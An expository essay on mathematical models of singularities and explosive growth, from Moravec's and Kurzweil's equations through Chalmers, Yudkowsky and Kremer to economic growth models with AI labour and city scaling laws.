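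The second equation also assumes that progress never gets harder. C still reaches infinity if researchers duplicate each other's work so badly that a community of size C achieves only √C times as much as the original one, which lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.5. But if each doubling of computing power doubles the work needed for the next, x ends up proportional to C, and both grow exponentially, at about 13 per cent a year if R = 0.1. Ord notes that Moore's law, the long-running regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, has needed more and more researchers to keep it going.

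When it was too late to change the paper, Solomonoff realized that brain-equivalent hardware might cost three to ten times as much as estimated. But he also thought the machines needed to match the research community might be smaller by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine can share everything they know, whereas scientists have to talk to each other. If this is right, a machine's research output rises faster than its size, which would make the feedback stronger than in the equations.

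### Moravec's search for the threshold

Hans Moravec tried to put Vinge's verbal argument into equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities, "world knowledge" W and computer speed V, in units chosen to remove the constants. The starting assumption was that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed:

V = e^W

The reasoning was that the effects of independent inventions multiply. If a better algorithm halves the computation needed for a task and a better circuit fits twice as many components into the same space, the two together give a fourfold gain.

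In the past, a roughly constant number of people added to knowledge at a steady pace, so dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = e^t, which is Moore's law. Now suppose that computers produce all the new knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed. Then dW/dt = e^W, and rearranging gives e^(−W) dW = dt. Integrating both sides, and setting the clock so that the infinity comes at time zero, gives

W = log(−1/t) and V = −1/t

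for negative t. Speed follows a hyperbola, because each gain in knowledge multiplies V and V sets the pace of the gains, so dV/dt = V². Knowledge also goes to infinity, but only as a logarithm.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working at their steady pace while machines gradually overtake them, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is

V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

Long before time zero, this growth follows Moore's law almost exactly, but it still ends in an infinity. The time left depends only on how much the machines contribute compared with people. When the two contribute equally, exactly one initial doubling time remains. The table shows the last years for an initial doubling time of two years.

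| Machines' contribution compared with people's | Current doubling time of computer speed | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1.98 years | 13.3 years |
| 10 per cent | 1.82 years | 6.9 years |
| Equal | 1 year | 2 years |
| Ten times | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |

Seven years before the end, computer speed is growing only a tenth faster than it always has. Anyone tracking speed alone could easily mistake that for noise. Measuring the share of research done by machines would give much earlier warning.

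Kendiukhov's two-phase model of 2020 is similar but cruder, with AI taking over from its engineers all at once. Kendiukhov estimated that human intelligence was 100 times the level of AI in 2019, by comparing a median estimate of the brain's computing speed with the speed of a leading supercomputer. AI would then need about ten years to catch up and two more to reach infinite intelligence, around 2030, which Kendiukhov treated as a lower bound. Published estimates of the brain's speed range over nearly twelve orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude moves the date by about five years.

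Kendiukhov also simulated growth with random shocks that get larger as AI improves. In one set of simulations, some runs exploded after 25 to 200 periods and others had not exploded by the end. But shocks of exactly this form prevent AI's level from ever becoming infinite, though it can still rise enormously. Under the Itô calculus that Kendiukhov used, the shocks push the reciprocal of the level away from zero, and the push grows without limit as the reciprocal approaches zero.

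Moravec soon decided that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computing. So he weakened the feedback to see when the infinity would disappear. It remained with V = e^√W and even with V = exp(W^¼). If computers do all the work and W starts at zero, the three versions reach infinity after 1, 2 and 24 units of time respectively. The infinity disappeared only when speed was proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth.

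The next case surprised him. Suppose that the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, and that the number of computers does too. Total computing power is then W². With people still contributing, dW/dt = W² + 1, and the solution is W = tan(t), which goes to infinity at t = π/2. Neither assumption sounds extravagant, and either one alone would give only exponential growth. (Sandberg describes Moravec's weakened feedbacks as concave, but a concave function grows no faster than a straight line and could not have produced an infinity. They all curve upwards once W is large enough.)

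The boundary therefore lay somewhere between V = W and V = W², and Moravec could not solve the equations there. He guessed that just short of an infinity "you get non-computably rapid growth". Four years later he had a better answer. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), starting from x = 1

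The solution is

x = (n/(n − t))^n

and the infinity comes at t = n. With n = 1 the exponent is 2 and the infinity is one unit of time away, while with n = 100 the exponent is 1.01 and it is a hundred units away. As n increases, the solution approaches e^t, so the infinity recedes but disappears only in the limit. For n = 100 the curve at t = 10 is just 1.7 times as high as the exponential. By t = 50 it is about 240 million times as high, with half the wait still to go.

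Moravec then looked for something between exponential growth and these curves, and multiplied x by a logarithm:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)^((n+1)/n)

Substituting L = 1 + log x gives the previous equation with L in place of x, so L, and therefore x, goes to infinity at t = n. If the power on the logarithm is exactly 1, x grows double exponentially, as described earlier.

Multiplying by a further factor of 1 + log(1 + log x) gives triple-exponential growth, and raising that factor to any power above 1 brings back the singularity. Moravec found the same threshold at the last logarithm, however many he added. He wondered whether the product of infinitely many such factors would be "still barely faster than linear, yet only infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". Just below the threshold, growth follows a tower of exponentials, which a computer can calculate until the numbers become too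 large for it to represent.

These results make blow-up look likely, since ordinary assumptions easily produce a power above 1, as with W². It also looks sensitive to those assumptions: a feedback that strengthens only with the logarithm of x does not cause blow-up.

### Kurzweil's second exponential

Kurzweil argued for growth just below this threshold. The derivation is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to the book *The Singularity Is Near*, and builds on an essay of 2001. It uses the same two quantities as Moravec's, but computer power is proportional to knowledge instead of exponential in it:

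V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Together these equations give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W grows exponentially. According to the appendix, the first equation is conservative because most innovations multiply computing power instead of adding to it.

Kurzweil's data, however, showed growth that was itself speeding up. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time of writing. To account for this, the appendix adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and makes them grow exponentially:

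N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. Integrating it gives double exponential growth:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is finite at every date. The feedback between knowledge and computers produces only the first exponential. The second comes from N, which is exogenous (set outside the model) and grows on a fixed schedule regardless of W.

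Sandberg could see no reason for this. Knowledge presumably makes the economy richer, and a richer economy can spend more on computing. Suppose N grows as knowledge to the power q, rather than as a fixed function of time. Then dW/dt is proportional to W^(1+q), and W reaches infinity in finite time for every positive q. If knowledge is growing at 40 per cent a year, the formula from the previous section gives a time to infinity of 2.5 years when q = 1, 5 years when q = ½, and 25 years when q = 0.1.

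Sandberg wrote that any positive feedback from W to the resources would have this effect. This is slightly too strong, because resources that rose only with the logarithm of W would again give double exponential growth. But the objection is a good one, because the equation treats resources as independent of progress, and Kurzweil's own words contradict that. The 2001 essay, as Sandberg summarises it, describes a feedback loop in which a process attracts more resources as it becomes more effective. The appendix likewise says that the growing power of technology drives economic growth.

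The data don't settle the matter either. In double exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks by the same proportion every half-century, whereas in hyperbolic growth it shrinks by the same amount. Kurzweil gives doubling times of three years, two years and one year, at dates roughly fifty years apart. Taken literally, these lie on a straight line that reaches zero around the middle of this century, which would mean hyperbolic growth. They are much too rounded to take literally, but they are certainly not evidence against growth becoming infinite in a finite time.

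The second exponential changes forecasts a few decades ahead less than one might expect. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil considered how long computers would take to match the brain's capacity if neurons were far more complex than current models assume. If they were a thousand times more complex, the match would come about 9 years later than forecast. A factor of a million would delay it by 17 years, and a factor of a billion by around 24. With a plain doubling every year, the delays would be 10, 20 and 30 years. Both sets of figures concern hardware and assume that the doublings continue.

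### The "Singularity Math Trialogue"

Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed these equations in an exchange published online as the "Singularity Math Trialogue". Moravec's results had shown that little feedback is needed to produce an infinity, so Kurzweil had to explain why the real feedback should be even weaker.

In the passage that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil found it hard to justify theoretically a growth rate equal to the size of knowledge raised to a power above 1. He thought he could justify a linear factor multiplied by a logarithmic one. His example was the internet. If the number of users, n, doubles, the network serves twice as many people, so its total value should contain a factor of n. Kurzweil thought that its value to each user grows only like log n, which makes the whole network worth n·log n. He contrasted this with Metcalfe's law, which puts the value at n².

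The appendix of 2005 turns the argument into a growth equation,

dW/dt = W + W·log W

which is Moravec's double exponential case. This step needs more than the internet example provides. It treats each piece of knowledge as a user of a network, and assumes that new knowledge appears at a rate proportional to the network's value. If one accepts all that but prefers Metcalfe's law, the equation contains W² and goes to infinity.

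W can reach infinity in a finite time even under a much weaker rule than Metcalfe's law. Suppose that the value of a network to each user grows as n^0.05. When the network grows from one million users to two million, its value to each user rises by 3.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under Kurzweil's logarithm. Yet W reaches infinity in a finite time under the first rule and not under the second. No one has measured the value of a network well enough to choose between them, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

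Kurzweil had another reason for stopping at the logarithm. He doubted that a finite world could hold infinite knowledge or process infinite information. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* likewise cites "apparently finite resources of matter and energy". This doubt led him to tentatively rule out anything faster than a double exponential, so the person most closely associated with the word "singularity" rejected the mathematical kind, as Ord also observes. He is surely right about that limit, but it is a poor reason for choosing an equation, since a double exponential takes only a little longer to outgrow any finite world.

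### Speed is not intelligence

All these equations track the amount of computing that money can buy, the speed of computers, or a stock of knowledge measured by its effect on computers. Solomonoff's model counts a thousand machines as a thousand researchers, whether or not any of them is cleverer than a human. Good's argument, however, was about machines that are better than people at designing machines. Sandberg found a "notable lack of models" of how such an intelligence explosion could occur. He thought this might be the most important problem in the field, because superintelligence could change humanity's situation more than anything else. He thought it might also be the hardest, because it seems to require some understanding of minds beyond the human level, or at least a way to bound their abilities and growth.

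The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated two processes that people often run together. In a speed explosion, computers at the human level design faster processors, then run on them and do the next round of design in less time. Each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next, so if the first takes two years, infinitely many fit into four. In an intelligence explosion, each system designs one that is more intelligent than itself. Either could happen without the other. (Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, although in the 1985 equations the machines become more numerous, and nothing is said about how fast each one thinks.)

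Chalmers combined growth in speed and intelligence in an example where each machine needs two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Both speed and intelligence then pass every finite level within four years. Without the doublings of speed, intelligence would grow only exponentially, at about 5 per cent a year, and would take 97 years to rise a hundredfold.

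The intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, it can design something 10 per cent more intelligent than anything people can design, and so 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. The same argument then applies to the next machine. At this rate, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, so the thesis only has to hold over that range, and only for some class of systems that people can build.

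The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because greater intelligence does not bring greater design ability, or because returns diminish. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound to only 21 per cent, however many generations follow. If the nth generation instead added 10/n per cent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), there would be no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take roughly 10^20 generations. The two sequences agree for the first two generations, so it would be hard to tell from a short run of successes which one was under way.

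Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can have very large effects on what gets designed. Turing, for example, designed a computer with a brain not so different from that of an average person, who designs nothing of the kind. This is some evidence that returns are high around the human level, but it doesn't show that they stay high for 49 generations, or that a machine slightly better than Turing would find the next improvement as easy as the last. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists diminishing returns and the difficulty of evaluating improvements among the main points that critics still press. A system that can't tell whether its successor is better may make no progress, even if better designs exist.

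Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. He conceded that if it works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restricted it to measures that agree well enough with people's intuitive sense of intelligence. He also reformulated the argument without relying on a measure of intelligence, for those who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version requires a capacity G, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, in that systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more again. It also requires a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science, which rises with G. If both exist and nothing intervenes, G explodes and H eventually passes any level.

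This is more precise than Good's paragraph, but Chalmers required only that H pass any given level once G is high enough. H could meet this condition while rising extremely slowly. A millionfold increase in programming ability could bring a barely noticeable improvement in science. He acknowledged that how closely such abilities go together in machines is an empirical question. The formal version also doesn't include time, so it applies equally to an explosion that takes a week and one that takes a thousand years.

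The AI theorist Marcus Hutter responded to Chalmers in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) and distinguished speed from intelligence more sharply. If a society of minds ran inside computers, speeding up the computers would accelerate the minds and their whole simulated world together. An outside observer would see an explosion of activity, but the minds inside would notice nothing, because everything around them would have sped up by the same factor. None of them would have become more intelligent. A society that did a century's research in a week would still be formidable to the outside world, even if its members were no cleverer than we are. But an equation for its speed does not establish whether it could solve problems that people could not solve with enough time.

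Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quoted Sandberg's remark about the lack of models in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and tried to state exactly what was missing. He argued that the key unknown is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, which then let it do more or better thinking. The return is how much it gains each time it does this.

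He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies down, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Yudkowsky sorted views about AI in the same way:

- With k below 1, there is a "fizzle". If the return on an amount of work w is only log w, a million units of work yield about 14, and reinvesting those 14 adds almost nothing.
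- With k slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy gradually, as earlier technologies have done, and no single system matters much.
- With k far above 1, and returns that arrive quickly, one system could improve itself far beyond human ability before anyone else caught up.

The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return per generation would have been the same as in the actual reactor, but each generation would have been about a thousand times shorter. The speed of AI growth would therefore also depend on the length of each generation, as well as on the return on reinvestment.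 A constant k above 1 gives exponential growth, which stays finite at every point in time, so the "explosion" in this argument doesn't require a mathematical singularity.

Fermi could calculate in advance roughly when the pile would sustain itself, because he understood neutrons and uranium. Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understands minds nearly as well, and hoped only to learn which of the three cases applies. He based his argument for high returns partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from its ape-like ancestors, which suggests that larger gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder to find. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Even the full version would concern what natural selection could do with brains, which may be a poor guide to what engineers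 or AI systems can do with software.

Yudkowsky presented the paper as an open problem. He proposed that each side next write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would prove it wrong. That would have been an advance on arguing over analogies, but such a curve still needs a measurable quantity on its axis. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) again defines a singularity as a capability I(t) that reaches infinity in finite time, which presupposes that one number can represent capability. In 2026 Ord still saw an "important gap of *actually modelling an intelligence explosion*", because the recent models he had reviewed tend to describe AI labour becoming cheaper and more plentiful but no more intelligent.

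## Growth models from economics

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil each modelled a single industry, whereas economists model whole economies that reinvest what they produce. In the simplest case, such an economy grows exponentially.

That case is Wassily Leontief's input-output model, which Sandberg included in the survey. It tracks what every sector of an economy buys from every other. Let X(t) be the list of the sectors' outputs in year t. One table of numbers, M, gives the goods that each sector uses up per unit of output. Another, B, gives the buildings and equipment that it needs per unit of yearly output. What remains for households is

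Y(t) = X(t) − MX(t) − B[X(t + 1) − X(t)]

where the last term pays for next year's extra capacity.

Suppose there is only one sector, which uses up half its output as materials and needs five units of equipment for every unit it makes in a year. An output of 100 leaves 50 units over. If households take none of them, those 50 units equip the sector to make 10 more next year, so output grows by 10 per cent a year. If households take 30, growth falls to 4 per cent. Neither rate ever changes, because an economy twice as large has twice as much to invest but also needs twice as much equipment to grow by the same percentage. With many sectors the equation is still linear, and none of its solutions grows faster than exponentially. (The survey gets a sign wrong when it rearranges the equation for full reinvestment. Output should be multiplied each year by B⁻¹(1 − M + B), which is 1.1 in this example.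 The printed version, B⁻¹(1 − M − B), gives −0.9.)

Leontief's economy can produce everything it needs. In most growth models, the economy can't produce workers, which slows growth. In the coursebook chapter *Theories of Endogenous Growth*, Parker (2019) explains that extra capital is worth less and less to a fixed number of workers, since "a typist doesn't need seven typewriters". Each round of saving and investment then adds less than the last, until growth stops. The growth theory of the 1950s avoided this result by adding technological progress from outside the model.

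Endogenous growth theory, which became prominent in the 1980s, treats technology as something the economy produces. Ideas, unlike typewriters, are nonrival, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. In Parker's example, everyone can use the same recipe for chocolate-chip cookies, but not everyone can eat the same chocolate chips. In the standard equations, 20 per cent more capital and 20 per cent better technology together raise output by 20 per cent, even with no more workers. So the cycle of investment need not slow down, and it may speed up.

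### Kremer's million years

The economist Michael Kremer applied this theory to nearly the whole of human history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from three assumptions about technology A and population N:

- Output is Y = AN^(1−s), where s is land's share of output. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
- Income per person stays at a subsistence level ȳ. If technology raises it, population grows until it has fallen back.
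- Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and each invention improves technology by the same percentage, so dA/dt = gNA, where g measures how inventive people are.

Income per person is Y/N, or AN^(−s). Setting this equal to ȳ gives N = (A/ȳ)^(1/s). If land's share is a third, doubling technology allows the same land to feed eight times as many people. The percentage growth rate of population is therefore 1/s times that of technology, which is gN, and so

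dN/dt = (g/s)N²

In this model, the feedback exponent is 2, so population reaches infinity in finite time. With a fixed population, technology would grow only exponentially. Growth is faster here because better technology feeds more people, who then have more ideas. Income per person never rises, because population growth cancels out every improvement.

The model predicts that population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer tested this on estimates covering 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. For each additional billion people, the annual growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires. Excluding data before 200 BC raised the figure only to 0.54, and three other sets of population estimates gave figures between 0.50 and 0.82. When Kremer estimated the exponent instead of fixing it at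 one, the growth rate rose as population to a power between 0.9 and 1.4, which puts the feedback exponent between 1.9 and 2.4. Applied to the three billion people alive in 1960, the main estimate implies that population would become infinite about 63 years later.

Much of this fit comes from recent centuries. With longer periods weighted more heavily, the slope hardly changes, but population explains 62 per cent of the variation in growth instead of 92 per cent. Growth was already accelerating before industrialization, however. By Kremer's figures, population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600.

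Estimates for such early dates are rough, but random errors would tend to hide the pattern. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth over the next period looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Kremer worried more that the people who compiled the estimates had used their own theory to fill gaps. As far as he could tell, they thought population levels off between great inventions. Filling gaps on that basis would also have biased the estimates against his model.

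Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the regions with the most land should have had the best technology and the densest populations when Europeans arrived. He calculated the densities his model predicts for 1500, choosing the growth constant g/s to match the Old World.

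| Region | Land (million km²) | Estimated people per km², 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunters and gatherers, and the Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and could not make fire. If population had no influence on technology, the four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which covers only about 680 square kilometres, died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off. The simple model cannot produce this outcome because its technology never declines.

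The ranking supports the idea that larger connected populations invent more, but the densities fit the exact equation less well. Matching the Old World's density takes a growth constant over six times the one from the world population data, and the model still gives the Americas less than a sixth of their estimated density. The comparison also covers only four regions, and they differed in more than size. Kremer mentions the quality of the land and the dates of separation.

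The prediction doesn't apply to modern countries, because ideas cross borders. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it could use technology invented anywhere.

World population had stopped following the equation by the time Kremer wrote. It grew by 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s but 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, even though it was almost 50 per cent larger in 1980 than in 1960. Kremer explained this with a fuller model in which population takes time to respond to better technology. As technology improves faster, population eventually can't keep up, so incomes rise. Richer people then have fewer children, and population growth slows without famine or collapse.

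The infinity disappears because income no longer stays at subsistence. Once population is constant, dA/dt = gNA gives only exponential growth in technology. If population grows at a fixed rate, technology grows double exponentially, as in Kurzweil's equation with its exogenous budget for computing.

### Research that uses capital

Sandberg next describes a model in which research needs capital as well as people, and cites it as "SS96". In the survey's bibliography, SS96 is a 1996 physics paper by Saleur and Sornette on complex exponents in "frustrated systems". The model appears instead in the paper by Johansen and Sornette. They credit the framework to the economist Paul Romer and say that they follow the presentation in *Advanced Macroeconomics*, a 1996 textbook by David Romer (no relation). The physics paper is two places below the textbook in their reference list, which may be why the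 survey cites the wrong one.

In this model, fixed shares of the capital stock K and the labour force go into research, and the rest produce goods. A fixed share of output becomes new capital, which never wears out. If population is constant, these shares and the labour force can be absorbed into two constants, b and c:

dA/dt = bK^β A^θ

dK/dt = cK^α A^(1−α)

The exponents β and θ say how strongly research responds to capital and to existing technology, and α, which is below 1, is capital's share of output. If capital were also fixed, technology would reach infinity in finite time only for θ above 1. But capital grows as technology improves, and this relaxes the condition to

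θ + β > 1

To see why, divide the second equation by the first. This removes time, and integrating what is left shows that K ends up growing as a power of A:

K ∝ A^m, where m = (2 − α − θ)/(1 − α + β)

(This holds for θ below 2 − α. Above that, θ exceeds 1 and technology grows faster than exponentially even if capital stays fixed.) Substituting this relation into the first equation gives dA/dt proportional to A^(θ+βm), so the feedback exponent is θ + βm. If θ + β is 1, then m is also 1, capital and technology grow at the same rate, and growth is exponential. Otherwise, θ + βm is on the same side of 1 as θ + β.

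If α is 1/3, θ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, neither technology nor capital has an exponent above 1 in research, but together they give a feedback exponent of 1.05. If technology is growing at 2 per cent a year once the two have settled into this pattern, it reaches infinity about 950 years later. Lowering β to 0.4 reduces the feedback exponent to 0.94, and growth gradually slows. Johansen and Sornette conclude that past innovation and capital can together produce explosive growth when neither could alone. An economist who estimated each effect separately, and found diminishing returns both times, could easily miss this combined effect.

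Parker expresses the condition in terms of "produced factors", the inputs that an economy can make for itself, which here are capital and technology but not labour. With a constant labour force, growth is explosive if doubling all of these factors more than doubles the output of research. Growth continues at a constant rate if the output exactly doubles, and fades if it less than doubles. With a growing labour force, even the middle case accelerates without end, although if labour grows exponentially the result is at most double exponential and stays finite at every date.

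### Ruling out infinity in advance

Economists have often excluded such exponents before looking at any data. In *Lecture notes in Economic Growth*, Groth (2015) describes a model where technology improves with an economy's accumulated investment, and rules out a learning exponent above 1 because output would become infinite in finite time, which is "not plausible". Sandberg thought economists generally chose the equations for knowledge in their published growth models to prevent an explosion.

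His main example was the work of Hakenes and Irmen, who argued for allowing only exponential growth. In 2004 they amended a model so that knowledge could neither become negative nor grow superexponentially. In 2007 they turned this into a general test, taking the ban on future infinities from Solow. They found that adding population growth to the model does not generally make the other exponents pass.

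Their ban on knowledge that starts from nothing at a definite date rules out equations with a feedback exponent p below 1. For these, the formula t* = 1/((p − 1)g) gives a negative number, which is the time since knowledge was zero. With p = ½ and growth of 2 per cent a year, knowledge began from nothing a century ago. That is absurd as history, but nobody would use the equation to describe the year 1800. Sandberg's reply that an abstract model need not hold for all time defends this equation as well as it defends one that goes to infinity in the future.

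Only an exponent of exactly 1 passes the test, and Ord notes that economists call this a "knife-edge" case. No measurement could distinguish 1 from 1.001. If a modeller chooses 1 because the alternatives are implausible in the very long run, the model's steady growth is not evidence about the next century. Kremer dealt with infinity more convincingly, by identifying what would stop population growth and showing that it had already begun to do so.

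### Ideas that get harder to find

Charles Jones, an economist, had a better argument against strong feedback, because it came from data. If dA/dt = gNA, technology should improve at a faster percentage rate whenever there are more people to do research. Population rose a great deal after the Second World War, but productivity growth stayed constant or fell. Kremer already discussed this objection in 1993, from a paper Jones had written the year before, and the standard reference is now Jones's article of 1995. It replaces Kremer's equation for ideas with

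dA/dt = δN^λ A^θ

where N is now the number of researchers and δ their productivity. Two kinds of diminishing returns enter through the exponents. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so λ is at most 1. This is the "stepping-on-toes effect". Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, the "fishing-out effect", so θ is below 1. (Ord writes θ as 1 − β, with a different β from the one in the research model.)

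With a fixed number of researchers, the feedback exponent is θ, so even exponential growth is impossible. If θ = 0, for example, each year adds the same absolute amount to technology. Starting from 2 per cent a year, the growth rate falls to 1 per cent after 50 years and half a per cent after 150. Steady growth requires a growing number of researchers. If their number grows at a rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/(1 − θ). On this view, technology has grown exponentially because it allowed population to grow exponentially, and progress would eventually nearly stop if population were stable.

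It might seem that Jones's equation removes the infinity from Kremer's model, but it doesn't. If population still stays at subsistence and supplies the researchers, its growth rate is proportional to

N^(λ − s(1−θ))

With λ = 1, θ = 0 and land's share s at a third, the power is ⅔, so the feedback exponent falls only from 2 to 1⅔. Population still becomes infinite in finite time. Ideas get harder to find, but each improvement in technology adds enough people to more than make up for it.

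Kremer used both long-run and recent history to estimate the two exponents. Assuming that technology now improves by 2 per cent a year while population grows by 1 per cent, and that land's share is a third, he found θ = 0.4 and λ = 1.2. These values fit both periods, but a λ above 1 means that doubling the population more than doubles the flow of ideas, which is the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Kremer mentions possible reasons, such as closer contact between thinkers in cities and greater specialisation. But three round numbers determine the estimate, so it isn't very reliable.

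Kremer had stronger grounds for ruling out θ above 1. An alternative theory might explain the history of population by technology that accelerates by itself, regardless of population size, but it would need θ to be about 4 if land's share is a third. A doubling of technology, such as the world had seen since the war, would then have raised technology's growth rate eightfold. Growth in income per person did speed up during the nineteenth century, from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year, but Kremer pointed out that it did not accelerate again on anything like that scale.

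Kremer and Jones therefore disagree less than it seems from their equations. Both of their models allow infinite growth as long as better technology leads to more researchers, but not once people stop having more children as they get richer. In either model, infinite growth in the future depends on whether anything could restore the link between technology and the number of researchers.

### AI as the research force

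AI could restore it, because AI systems can do research and better technology makes them cheaper to run. Let A now measure the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, C. As Ord shows, the total AI labour is then CA. Putting this in place of N in Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(λ+θ)

If computing power is constant, the feedback exponent is λ + θ, and efficiency reaches infinity in finite time when

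λ + θ > 1

This resembles the condition θ + β > 1 because in both models existing technology contributes to research twice. It helps researchers directly, and it increases an input to research, which is capital in David Romer's model and AI labour here. Doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the research force, and the question is whether this increases the flow of ideas by more than the flow falls as ideas become harder to find.

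Suppose λ is 0.7 and efficiency initially grows at 100 per cent a year, compounded continuously. With θ = 0.5, the feedback exponent is 1.2 and efficiency reaches infinity after five years. With θ = 0.1, the exponent is 0.8 and growth slows.

Even in the slower case, where growth never becomes infinite, feedback from AI labour can make progress several times faster if computing power keeps growing. If computing power rises by 10 per cent a year, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/(1 − λ − θ) times 10 per cent, or 35 per cent a year. If human researchers did the work instead and their number rose by 10 per cent a year, the rate would be under 8 per cent.

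The equation assumes that AI does all the research, although Ord notes that models can also mix human and AI labour and let the AI share rise.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend Jones's approach to an economy with many sectors. As in Leontief's model, the sectors form a network, but the links run through ideas, so that research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Automation can strengthen two feedback loops:

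- In the technological loop, progress in each field of research speeds up progress in the others.
- In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

In this model, growth becomes superexponential when the combined strength of the two feedback loops overcomes the diminishing returns to ideas. This generalises the result from the research model with capital, where two feedbacks could cause an explosion together even though each was too weak to do so alone.

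Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks, which arise when some necessary tasks remain slow, did not overturn this result as long as tasks were automated fast enough.

The general condition is more useful than the six-year figure because it shows what would have to be measured, and that software research alone is not enough to judge AI's effect. The date depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find in each sector, and on whether software research can be fully automated while much other work still needs people. The proviso about bottlenecks is also demanding, since many sceptics expect automation to be slow.

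### Cities and shorter cycles

Increasing returns also appear in data on cities. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues published *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, which compared cities of different sizes. In the United States, total wages rose roughly as population to the power 1.12, new patents to the power 1.27, and the number of petrol stations to the power 0.77. A city with twice the population would therefore have about 2.2 times the wages and 2.4 times the patents, but only 1.7 times the petrol stations. Larger cities produce more per person and need less infrastructure per person. Larger animals, unlike larger cities, have a slower pace of life, including a slower heartbeat.

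Bettencourt and colleagues turned this into a growth equation, which Sandberg reproduces. A city of size X has resources Y₀X^p. It spends R a year on maintaining each unit of its size, and E on adding a new one. Whatever is left after maintenance goes into growth:

dX/dt = (Y₀/E)X^p − (R/E)X

If p is below 1, maintenance eventually takes up all the resources, and the city stops growing, as an animal does. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1 and the city starts with more resources than maintenance requires, it reaches infinite size in finite time.

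Suppose p is 1.15 and the city starts with enough resources to grow by 5 per cent a year, but maintenance takes the equivalent of 3 percentage points. The city initially grows at 2 per cent a year, and the solution reaches infinity after about 204 years. The simple formula for t* gives 333 years for the same initial growth rate. The time to infinity is shorter here because maintenance takes a smaller share of the resources as the city grows.

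The exponents come from comparing cities at about the same time, but the equation applies them to one city over many years. A large city may be productive partly because it attracts ambitious people from smaller ones, which wouldn't work if every city grew together. Kremer faced a similar problem with countries, and could test his theory across regions only because the sea had separated them.

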